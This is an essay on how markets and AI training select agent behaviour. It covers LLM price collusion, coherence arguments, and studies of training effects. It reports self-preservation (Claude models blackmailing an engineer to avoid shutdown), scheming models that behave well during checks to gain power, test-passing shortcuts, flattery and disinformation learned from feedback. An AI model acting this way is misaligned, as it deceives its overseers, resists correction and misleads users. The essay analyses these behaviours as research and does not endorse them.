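Language model agents do not always keep prices high. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a more competitive market, in which two sellers offer identical products and every customer buys from the cheaper one, so the competitive price is roughly equal to cost. When agents saw every past price, including their rival's, and set a new price each round, they kept prices high. When agents saw only a summary of their own results and chose a mix of prices every 25 rounds, prices fell to near the competitive level.

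Bichler and colleagues also changed one feature at a time in a market like the one Fish and colleagues had used. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices the most. Choosing a mix of prices instead of a single one made little difference.

Ordinary learning algorithms usually ended up near the competitive price in the harsher market. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in every possible way, and 25 of the 28 pairings were competitive after ten million rounds. But pairs of algorithms that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000 rounds, which would take 68 years if a shop changed its price once an hour.

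Low regret doesn't guarantee a competitive price either. Prices can stay high even when two sellers each earn about as much as they would have with the best fixed price chosen in hindsight. Swap regret, a stricter measure, is how much more a seller would have earned by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged the first. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that if both sellers keep swap regret low, their profits must fall almost to zero.

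Language-model agents that saw only summaries earned 71 to 72 percent of the total profit over 2,000 rounds against the slow learners, mainly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting with high prices. In an illustrative run, an agent that saw every price faced an opponent with a fixed rule, which raised its price after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. From the third round on, the agent matched the opponent's price instead of undercutting it. Tied sellers split the customers, so the opponent made a sale every round and kept raising its price. By round 21, both were charging the highest price allowed.

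So some agents earned more by lowering prices and others by raising them, and the instruction to maximize profit was not enough to predict which. The language models did not always win, either. One learning algorithm that used its rival's prices kept its own price just below the language model's high price and took 71 percent of the profit.

### Sellers who talk to each other

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, looked for collusion in an auction with five sellers, who valued each unit of metal at $80, and five buyers, who valued it at $100. When the sellers, all running on GPT-4.1, could message each other, they asked for higher and more similar prices, and the average trade price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages. When a "CEO" also threatened to decommission sellers who failed to keep healthy profit margins, the average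 rose to about $96. A warning that a regulator was reading the messages lowered the average to $86 when the CEO had made no threat, but had almost no effect when the CEO had.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price because it is halfway between $80 and $100. But with five buyers and five sellers, supply equals demand at any price in that range, so even $96 is a competitive equilibrium price. The messages and threats changed the sellers' behavior, but the price alone doesn't show that the market stopped being competitive.

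Coordination didn't clearly raise profits, either. Sellers who could send messages earned $451 in total over 30 rounds, compared with $613 for sellers who couldn't, though both figures varied a lot between runs. At the average prices, these profits correspond to roughly 43 and 80 trades, out of a possible 150. Like the GPT-5.4 agents in Smith's auction, sellers who held out for a better price missed many trades.

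Agrawal and colleagues also counted one-cent price cuts as a possible signal of cooperation between sellers. Struski and colleagues found the same small price changes among buyers and sellers who could not send messages. They argue that a price above the competitive level indicates collusion only if agents that aren't colluding would have reached the competitive level.

### High prices that earn too little

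The same objection applies to the pricing experiments. A price can stay high because sellers fear retaliation, or because their algorithms never found a more profitable one. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any price above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without human design. This includes prices that stay high only because the algorithms failed to learn. Lee notes in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) that several researchers have traced apparent collusion among older algorithms to too little experimentation or to the way the algorithms learn.

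Lee's own experiment contains clear examples of high prices without successful collusion. In September 2026 he ran a four-seller version of the same market using the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning set to the minimum. The competitive price was $1.33 and the monopoly price was $2.05. When all four sellers ran on GPT-5 nano, their prices averaged $2.62 and never settled, and their profits were slightly below the competitive level.

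In four of 20 markets run entirely by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, all the sellers stayed at $3.00, the price they had happened to choose in the first round. Each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition. Under the demand formula, any one seller that cut its price to $1.80 would have earned about 16 times as much in that round. In their notes, the agents described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

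Sellers in most of the other Gemini markets, and in nearly all those run by Claude Haiku 4.5, earned profits close to a monopolist's. Across all their markets, the Claude sellers captured an average of 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopolist could make, and the Gemini sellers captured 72 percent. But it is doubtful that fear of punishment explains these profits, because after the first 30 rounds the agents had mostly stopped reacting when a competitor newly undercut them. They lowered their own prices only about a fifth of the time. Fish and colleagues have better evidence of tacit collusion, since their agents tended to respond to a price cut with lower prices for several rounds.

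An agent that doesn't retaliate is easy to exploit. In markets with a mix of models, DeepSeek's agents charged slightly less than the others and earned the most. Gemini's agents did the most to raise the price but earned less than DeepSeek's and Claude's. A business that cares only about its own profit would prefer DeepSeek's agent as long as its competitors use Gemini's. If every business switched to DeepSeek's, prices would drop sharply, because markets with only DeepSeek agents captured 24 percent of the extra profit.

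In real markets, sellers will also differ in other ways. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with open models in which prices were 22 percent above the competitive level when the sellers were alike. The figure fell to 10 percent when some sellers were more patient than others, and to 7 percent when some had more data. Adding sellers also broke up the collusion. Differences in model size did not break it up, because one seller then led and the other followed.

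### Gas stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German gas stations, which used older kinds of pricing software. As Lee reports, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted such software, but not when only one had. If the software had only judged demand better, a single adopter should have gained something too. The pattern suggests that the programs were responding to each other, though it can't show whether they had learned to punish price cuts or had only stopped making them.

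Lee also cites research showing that faster pricing software can raise prices for all sellers, even when only some of them have it, and that repricing programs on Amazon behave in ways consistent with tacit collusion. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which firms that adopted AI pricing later raised their markups faster than other firms. Firms choose whether to adopt AI pricing, so some of that difference may have other causes. But it is hard to argue from this evidence that pricing software has made markets more competitive.

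### Which ideal?

The assumption that AI agents will behave as if they were rational is consistent with several different prices. In the market Fish and colleagues used, perfect competitors who ignored their own effect on prices would charge $1, the cost of a unit. Sellers who maximized profit one round at a time would charge $1.47, and sellers who thought about future rounds could charge $1.92. Bichler and colleagues point out that the theory of repeated games allows many outcomes but doesn't determine which one a given pair of agents will reach.

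In the double auction, by contrast, economists have a clear prediction for the market as a whole but, according to *An \`Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency* (2026), no theory of what a rational trader should do. So we can't tell whether a GPT-5.4 agent that waited for one more cent was making a mistake unless we know how likely the other traders were to give in.

A forecaster has to say which ideal the agents should approach and what the other agents in the market are like. Most of these agents were told to maximize their own profit or earnings, and none were told to make the market efficient or the price accurate. Gemini 3 Flash earned more by following a bubble than it could have by sticking to the correct price. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4, yet it still charged 22 percent more than the Nash price. If future agents get better at earning profits, a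 forecaster who expects prices to move closer to cost could get even the direction wrong.

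## Training an AI system as a selection process

An AI agent's behavior when told to maximize profit depends on how its developer trained it. A language model is a neural network, and a very large set of numbers called weights determines how it responds to text. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting its weights until it predicts human writing well. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, called the reward, for each attempt. Software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

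| | Market | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Firms' methods | What the model does on different attempts |
| What lasts | A firm's rule and its capital | The weights |
| Selection criterion | Realized profit | Reward |
| How fast it acts | Often decades | Often days or weeks |
| When it stops | When the firm closes | Usually when training ends |

### What reward can reach

Suppose a model that writes code can either fix a bug or use a shortcut that makes the tests pass without fixing it. The shortcut always earns a reward of 1. An honest fix earns 0.7 on average, because some honest fixes fail. Let p be the chance that the model takes the shortcut. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, each update changes the logarithm of the odds of the shortcut by an average of

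η p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀)

Here η sets the size of the updates, r₁ is the reward for the shortcut and r₀ is the average reward for an honest fix. The term p(1 − p) is largest when the model takes the shortcut half the time and zero when it always does the same thing. In the second case selection can't change the model's behavior, just as it can't change the mix of firms in a market of identical bakeries.

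The odds of the shortcut grow about 25 times as fast when p is one half as when it is one in a hundred. If p is one in a million and the model makes 10,000 attempts, there is a 99 percent chance that it never tries the shortcut. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) think that many current models probably finish training without learning some kinds of cheating that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried them. Alchian's travelers would have had the same problem if none of them had picked the road with gasoline.

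Training differs from a market in how it produces changes. The owner of a bakery can't learn from losses alone what to change, whereas training software calculates, for each of the model's weights, whether raising or lowering it would make the rewarded behavior more likely, and then adjusts all the weights at once. This makes training closer to a baker's trial and error than to bankruptcy. But each step starts from what the model already does, so training, like Alchian's nearsighted grasshopper, can miss better solutions that are further away.

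A market also sorts many firms, while training alters one system. After a wage rise has closed most of the hand bakeries, the few that are left can expand if wages fall again. When training removes a habit from a model, nothing comparable is left unless the developer kept an older copy. (Developers also choose between whole models, and so do their customers, but that selection works more like a market.)

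Finally, a bakery faces the test of profit every day it is open, but a released model usually keeps the weights it had when training ended, even if its new work would have received a low reward. It is then like the bakery whose owner used machines because he liked them, after the wage has fallen. People also have to design rewards, unlike profit. If a test case contains an error, a model gets more reward for satisfying the faulty test than for writing correct code.

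### Taxi rides in a circle

Enke thought that strong enough competition would leave only firms that waste almost nothing. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, makes a similar argument about AI systems. In the article's example, an agent in Berkeley would rather be in San Francisco, so it pays $50 for a taxi there. Once there, it would rather be in San Jose, so it pays another $50. But it also prefers Berkeley to San Jose, so it pays $50 more to go back, and has spent $150 to end up where it started.

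A less obvious example uses a pattern of choices that many people make. Offered $1 million for certain or a 90 percent chance of $5 million, most take the certain million. Offered a 10 percent chance of $1 million or a 9 percent chance of $5 million, most take the second gamble. No one who maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value the outcomes, could do both. If u is the value of each prize and getting nothing counts as zero, the first choice means that

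u($1 million) > 0.9 u($5 million)

and the second means that

0.09 u($5 million) > 0.1 u($1 million)

Multiplying the second line by ten gives the opposite of the first.

Arbital shows how this contradiction can cost the agent money. A switch decides which of the two smaller gambles the agent will get, and it starts on the 10 percent chance of $1 million. The agent pays a penny to move it to the other gamble. Someone then rolls a ten-sided die, and nine times out of ten both gambles lose. Otherwise, the agent faces a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90 percent chance of $5 million, so it pays another penny to move the switch back. Either way, it ends up a penny or two poorer than if it had left the switch alone.

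The argument is that anything strong enough to produce a very capable agent will also tend to remove this kind of wasteful behavior. Reinforcement learning would reward the agent for skipping the taxi rides, its programmers would object to the bill, and a sufficiently capable agent might notice the problem itself. None of this requires a concern for rationality or any knowledge of decision theory, because the rides are plainly wasteful.

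Arbital claims that people won't be able to predict any large, specific inconsistency in such an agent, because the agent can easily remove any that people can easily spot. It mentions possible exceptions, such as inconsistencies that do the agent no harm. Arbital doesn't conclude that the agent would be perfectly coherent, which would take too much computation, and it warns developers not to rely for safety on the assumption that an advanced agent will be coherent.

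### How strong is the pressure?

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examined a stronger version of this argument, which says that advanced AI systems will behave as if they maximized expected utility because any other agent would be open to a series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss. An agent acts as if it maximized expected utility if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: it can compare any two options, even if only to find them equally good.
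- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of C is small enough, but not when it is large enough.
- Independence: mixing the same third option into two gambles doesn't change which one it prefers.

The taxi rides rely on a violation of transitivity, and the switch relies on a violation of independence. But Bales points out that nobody has found a case where violating continuity leads to a sure loss. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a one-in-ten risk of some disaster, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. That may be odd, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent avoids a risk in return for the penny.

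Bales also cites Elliott Thornley, who argues that violating completeness need not cause such a loss either. Suppose an agent has no preference between a sunny apartment and a quiet one, both at $1,000 a month. It still has no preference between them when the sunny one costs $1,010, though it prefers the sunny one at $1,000 to the sunny one at $1,010. It might swap the sunny apartment at $1,000 for the quiet one, and then the quiet one for the sunny one at $1,010. But it can avoid paying the extra $10 for nothing if it never accepts an option worse than one it has already turned down, even though no utility function fits its preferences. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness can still succeed if one only wants to predict behavior.

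Even where a sure loss is possible, an agent may not be worth fixing. One of Bales's examples comes from business. Suppose a company's three directors rank a new oven, a new shop and a new van as follows:

| Director | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Oven | Shop | Van |
| Bob | Shop | Van | Oven |
| Carol | Van | Oven | Shop |

By majority vote, the board prefers the oven to the shop, the shop to the van and the van to the oven, so its preferences are circular, like the taxi passenger's. Many boards in highly competitive industries still decide by majority vote, presumably because nobody exploits the circularity or because voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

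An AI system could be in a similar position. Its circular preferences cost it money only if somebody knows about them and can offer the right trades. Most swindlers instead use lies or better information, which work just as well on a perfectly consistent victim. Effort that goes into making the system consistent could instead go into teaching it about finance. Bales therefore expects AI systems to move toward expected-utility maximization without necessarily getting very close, and mainly in situations they often encounter. He adds in a note that, with current methods, these are probably situations like those in training.

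AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that some pressure pushes agents toward coherence, but "for all we know, so weakly as to be often irrelevant." According to AI Impacts, an agent that corrects its own inconsistency must be able to detect it, stand to lose enough from it to make it a priority, see the loss as a reason to change, and be able to change its own preferences. Similar conditions apply to developers who might correct the agent.

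The selection pressure could be very weak. In a made-up example, circular taxi rides are possible in one of every 10,000 training tasks and reduce the reward on that task by a tenth. Getting rid of them would raise the average reward by only a thousandth of one percent. Selection would favor the change, but other changes would matter far more.

Bales also objects that the conclusion is empty unless one says what the agent might care about. Any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function may refer to times and actions. The taxi passenger, for example, could value being in San Francisco at noon, San Jose at one and Berkeley at two. The consistency tests for shoppers avoided this problem by assuming that the shopper cared only about amounts of food. AI Impacts replies that, in practice, an agent that becomes more consistent will probably end up with a tidier version of the goals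 it started with. If it has been trading red balls for anywhere between 10 and 15 blue ones, it is more likely to settle on a rate of 12 than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. That seems plausible, but a forecaster must then first know the agent's original goals.

So the argument supports only the weak version of selection, which predicts a direction of change, and it is of very little help in predicting which goal the system will pursue.

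### Three drivers on the same road

Mallen and Shlegeris try to predict which goals training will favor. Their model treats a single network as something like a population of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the network that affect what the system does. A pattern gains influence if the behavior it produces leads training to strengthen it. Some patterns amount to motives, because they favor whichever action seems likely to bring about a certain result. This is also an as-if model, because Mallen and Shlegeris use motives only to predict behavior and don't claim that the network contains anything that looks like one.

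They consider a coding agent that earns reward by passing tests and by getting a good score from another model that grades its work. At least three kinds of motive could earn it the highest reward:

- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself, or something very close to it.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run, such as a world full of paperclips. It earns high reward so that it will still have influence after its release, when it can pursue that goal.
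- A kludge is a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing tests when there are tests and pleasing the grader when there is a grader.

Training may not select for the motive that the developer intended. If the developer wants an agent that follows instructions, but disobeying them sometimes earns a higher reward, training will push against that goal.

All three kinds behave the same way in training and earn the same reward. In the formula for the coding shortcut, r₁ − r₀ would be zero, so reward would not favor any of them and other influences would decide the outcome. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that one general motive might be simpler for a network to represent than a long list of narrow ones, which favors reward-seekers and schemers. There are also far more possible long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favors schemers. A kludge, however, is faster because it can act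 without working out how each action serves a distant goal. Habits from pretraining can also preserve motives that earn less than the highest reward. Nobody knows how to weigh these considerations, so the model is more useful for listing candidates than for choosing between them.

Alchian's economist could predict where the traffic would be after the gasoline moved, because stalled travelers were waiting on every road. But training leaves only one traveler, the AI system, and we have to predict what that traveler will do. Suppose she has always driven on the road with the gas stations. She may go wherever there is gasoline, she may take that road out of habit, or she may need fuel to reach a distant city. As long as the stations stay where they are, we can't tell which of these drivers she is. If the gasoline moves, the first driver changes roads and the second runs out of fuel. The third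 heads for the city if she already has a full tank.

After its release, a reward-seeker might keep doing whatever would have earned reward in training, in case it is still being trained. A schemer would try to gain power, which is useful for almost any long-term goal. A kludge's behavior would depend on its pieces, and it may behave much as it did in training.

Developers check a model before releasing it, which adds a second round of selection. For example, they might credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept, and the developers could then retrain it. A schemer would have reason to refuse, because it wants to be released. Such checks can remove some bad motives while favoring others that are better hidden. If developers keep retraining a model until it passes, they may just teach it to behave well during checks.

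Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model leaves a lot out. What a system learns early in training can determine what it tries later, so the order of events may matter. Systems that share a written memory could also pick up habits from one another after training ends. A system that can think about its own goals might change them, and those changes could matter more than anything reward selected.

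### Do language models choose consistently?

If training removes visible waste, trained models should do fairly well on tests of consistency. Andrews reviewed many such tests in August 2026. One of the earliest, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in decisions about risk, time, food, and sharing with others. The model averaged above 0.997 on Afriat's efficiency index in all four areas, higher than people scored in comparable experiments. On the earlier interpretation of the index, it wasted less than 0.3 percent of its money on average.

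But each test had only two goods and few budgets. A shopper who always spends half her money on each good would score a perfect 1, so the result may reflect a simple habit. Andrews also reports that consistency dropped substantially when another researcher told models to answer as a biotechnology expert or an economist.

Forecasting provides better evidence that training can remove inconsistency without aiming at it. Andrews cites a study that used reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct forecasts. The model's forecasts also became more consistent with one another, as Arbital's argument predicts, even though the training did not reward consistency. But Andrews also cites researchers who could still construct bets and trades guaranteed to take money from language models.

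In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several small open models on the four conditions for expected-utility maximization. Models that reasoned at length before answering met the conditions more often than models that answered immediately. When choosing between a gamble and a sure payment, Qwen3-4B with reasoning almost always took the option worth more on average, without being told to.

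The same model did much worse in other tasks. When a prompt told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled, whatever the odds. It also strongly preferred gambles with known odds to gambles with unknown odds. On average, it would pay up to $7.89 for an item such as a mug or notebook but would sell it for as little as $5.17. Someone who repeatedly sold it a mug at the higher price and bought it back at the lower one would make $2.72 each time. People usually make the opposite error and ask more for an item than they would pay for it. Tak and colleagues suspect that training has taught models to name a fair price instead of a selfish one. If so, training may have created this weakness instead of removing it.

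Larger models might be expected to choose more consistently. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world. In the largest models, less than 1 percent of preferences formed cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A single utility function also fit the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this finding more stringently in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of these statements, or ones like them from the same collection, and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. In an invented example, a country might let its citizens criticize the mayor, then the mayor and the governor, and so on up to the president. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers the fourth version to some unrelated statement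 should not reject the fifth version in favor of that statement. The table shows how often a model's rate of choosing a version held steady or rose at every step from the least desirable version to the most.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
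| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models much more consistent, but it made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Consistency did not rise steadily with size, since GPT-5.4 mini was more consistent than the full-sized GPT-5.4 both times. The models could tell which version was better. When asked directly, GPT-5.4 picked the better of two versions 99 percent of the time.

A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been through pretraining scored 10.1 percent. The gap between that and 79.5 percent is tentative evidence that later training produced most of the consistency, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the pretrained version differently. They used the probabilities it gave to each answer, which could reveal small dips that the other models' answers would hide.

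The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. Most of the curves rose overall, and knowing which version a model was shown helped predict its choice. A forecaster could therefore use a utility function to predict roughly what these models will choose, but should expect it to get many close comparisons wrong.

The size of the error also depends on the subject. Among models with reasoning, the average score was 89 percent for statements about life and species but only 39 percent for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people's writings disagree more about freedom and religion, and that models reproduce the disagreement. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found similar unevenness when it tested whether five models' moral choices fit a single ranking of principles. The choices fit a single ranking in 36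 of 60 sets. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of 12 sets. The results also depended on the severity of the cases and the order of the options.

A model's good record on budgets or gambles is thus some reason to predict that it will behave consistently in similar tasks, but much weaker evidence of how it will behave when selling mugs or judging civil liberties.

### Passing the test and failing the audit

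Most of these studies tested models as they were. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, changed a model's training and then checked how it behaved in other situations. They work at Anthropic, whose Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional tests that each gave the model a goal and a chance to pursue it by unethical means. For example, models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

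To reduce bad behavior on the tests, Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of similar scenarios, kept the responses in which the model avoided that behavior, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. The rate of bad behavior fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the responses also explained the ethical reasons for avoiding the behavior, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much training text.

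The problem looked almost solved on the tests, but a broader automated audit of the models in situations unlike the training scenarios did not show a corresponding improvement. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training is risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without making it much less common.

They then tried training text that looked quite different from the tests. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model has nothing to gain and takes no action. This reduced bad behavior on the tests just as much, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on the audit. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the rate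 of bad behavior was 19 percent.

The training was mostly by imitation instead of by reward, though Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when they used the same scenarios in reinforcement learning. The experiments also used one company's older models, and even the broader audit covered a limited set of situations. We can't infer either model's motives from these results. But they are a real example of two models that are about equally fit by one criterion and behave differently elsewhere, which is possible under Mallen and Shlegeris's model.

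Anthropic's released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included scenarios like the blackmail tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on such scenarios. Someone forecasting from the blackmail tests alone would have expected the two models to be about equally safe.

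## Competition among AI systems for users and buyers

A released model usually keeps its weights, but people keep choosing between it and other models. Developers decide which models to release or withdraw, customers decide which to use, and rival developers decide which to copy. A model can therefore become more or less common without changing, like the bakeries in the wage example.

| Who selects | What they select on | What they can miss |
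|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Benchmark scores, testers' impressions, safety tests | Any fault that nobody tests for |
| Small group of trial users | Thumbs up or down, preferences between two answers, amount of use | Whether an answer was true, or good for them later |
| Customers | Price, reputation, results they can see | Harm to other people, faults that appear late |
| Rival developers | Visible success | What caused the success |

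The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98 percent on a set of very hard math problems and 100 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws. Such scores may win customers, but a test on which one model scores 100 percent can't identify a better successor or show whether the model is honest about its work.

### Flattery that passed the tests

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains models by scoring their answers on several reward signals, and that this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

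The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but no release test measured flattery. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' ratings over the testers' impressions.

The ratings had influenced both the training and the decision to release, so the trial was badly suited to catching a fault they had helped cause. Suppose 80 percent of users approve of a flattering answer and 70 percent approve of an honest one. Training on their approval makes the model more flattering. A trial then shows the flattering model ahead by 10 points, and adding more users would only make the company more confident in the mistaken conclusion that this model is better.

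OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. It didn't wait to see whether any of them would leave, so sales had little to do with the model's withdrawal. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we can't tell how much of the model's flattery was caused by user ratings.

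OpenAI had used tests of deception mostly to track progress, but it then promised to block a release over deception or personality problems even if trial users liked the model.

### Selfish AIs in an ordinary market

Economists have long worked with models of selfish agents, and they commonly assume that these agents have stable desires, know everything, make no mistakes and perfectly enforce every deal. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once complained that the economist Robin Hanson treated AIs as black boxes that resemble people. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson found this odd, because critics usually complain that the agents in economic models are not human enough. He wrote that, to a first approximation, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs.

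He thought that a better model would include things that only AIs can do, such as copying themselves, saving backups and running at different speeds. AIs might also open their minds to inspection to show that they mean what they say. (That might just move the deception back to whatever process produced their beliefs, so inspectors might also need a record of where the beliefs came from.)

Yudkowsky argued that an economy of truly selfish people would collapse or need vastly more policing. Hanson thought it would need only somewhat more. But his answer depends on someone being able to enforce deals. A selfish baker delivers the cakes she has sold because her customers can sue her. One of Hanson's readers doubted that people could count on AIs far more capable than themselves to keep respecting human property rights, and Hanson's simple models don't settle that question.

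Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will make AIs selfish even if their developers don't intend it. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all three conditions. He expects companies to prefer an agent that tries not to get caught breaking the law over one that refuses to break it, because the first has more options. He also thinks an AI that a company's daily operations depend on is more likely to last than one that is easy to switch off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, warns of "survival of the most addictive."

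Hendrycks defines selfish behavior as behavior that helps a system spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. This is another as-if model, and part of his conclusion follows nearly automatically from the definition. Even an assistant that spreads because it gives sound medical advice is helping itself to spread. The controversial claim is that the traits that spread will be bad for people, which depends on what customers and developers reward. In one of his own examples, Microsoft's monopoly favored Internet Explorer, but people abandoned the browser as it gained a reputation for being slow, unstable and insecure. Here a safety problem helped drive users to competitors because they had heard about it.

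### Developers are not mutations

Hendrycks supports his argument with the Price equation, which extends the covariance formula from the wage example. Let x be some trait of a model, and let w be the factor by which the model's use grows. Then

change in average x = Cov(w, x) / average w + E(w Δx) / average w

Here Δx is the difference between a model and its successor, and E is an average over current use. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes from one version to the next.

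Suppose two assistants each have half of all users. One flatters in 10 percent of its answers and the other in 30 percent, so the average is 20 percent. Over a year, use of the first stays level while use of the second grows by a fifth. Selection raises the average to about 20.9 percent. But if both developers also retrain their models to flatter 5 percentage points less often, the average falls to about 15.9 percent.

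This is a serious reply to Hendrycks, because developers choose many of the changes deliberately, while mutations arise whether or not they help. Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model* gives an example. OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses to write working demonstrations of how to exploit a software flaw, though some paying customers would presumably want them.

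Hendrycks could answer that developers make these choices under competition. If the first developer in the example copies the second one's model, the average rises to 30 percent, far more than selection alone would produce. He expects developers who care about safety to face rivals who take shortcuts. He concedes that unprecedented coordination could prevent the competition and so stop the selection. The equation shows that a forecaster needs to know what developers are trying to build as well as what sells, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement.

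### What wins over an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train models directly on competitive success. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning versions. In a second kind of training, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

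El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked the texts for harmful content three times, and they averaged the results. The table shows results for the second kind of training. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model to the original, so 50 percent would mean no improvement.

| Task and harmful content | Qwen win rate | Qwen texts flagged, before and after | Llama win rate | Llama texts flagged, before and after |
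|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9%, 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Elections: populism | 53.0% | 26.7%, 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7%, 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 57.5% | 1.6%, 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0%, 1.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7%, 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8%, 5.5% |

Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten comparisons, although the models were told to stay truthful. The result was clearest for Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. Some of the falsehoods were small. For example, one trained model wrote that 80 people had died in a bombing that killed at least 78.

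The evidence on sales is much weaker than El and Zou's summary suggests. They pair a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from two versions of Llama with different training. The 14 percent rise is from about 23 flagged pitches to 27, and all of it comes from one of the three checks. In the other two, GPT-4o flagged 26 pitches both before and after training.

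Deception and success didn't always increase together, either. Qwen's pitches became somewhat more deceptive but hardly sold better, while Llama's posts became more engaging and more accurate. El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's pitches, and they preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, so the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to simulated customers. But GPT-4o flagged so few pitches that lies can explain only a small part of that gain.

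When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies, the models again became more persuasive. Averaged over both models and both kinds of training, populism rose 19 percent, misrepresentation in sales rose 18 percent, disinformation in elections didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The kinds of harmful content that increased therefore depended partly on who was judging.

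### When a lie stops paying

The simulated customers chose once, based only on the pitch, and never received the product. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A real buyer who received a plastic case could return it and leave a bad review.

The lie might also be illegal, since Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive sales practices in the United States. But the law changes what the market selects for only if enforcement is likely enough to make lying unprofitable. Suppose a false claim adds $10,000 to a seller's profit and the penalty is $300,000. If the seller has a 5 percent chance of having to pay, the expected penalty is $15,000 and the lie loses money on average. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected penalty is $3,000 and the lie makes money on average.

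Suppliers can also restrict what customers train their models to do. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models in a similar way, the company's system rejected the election task. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract engagement.
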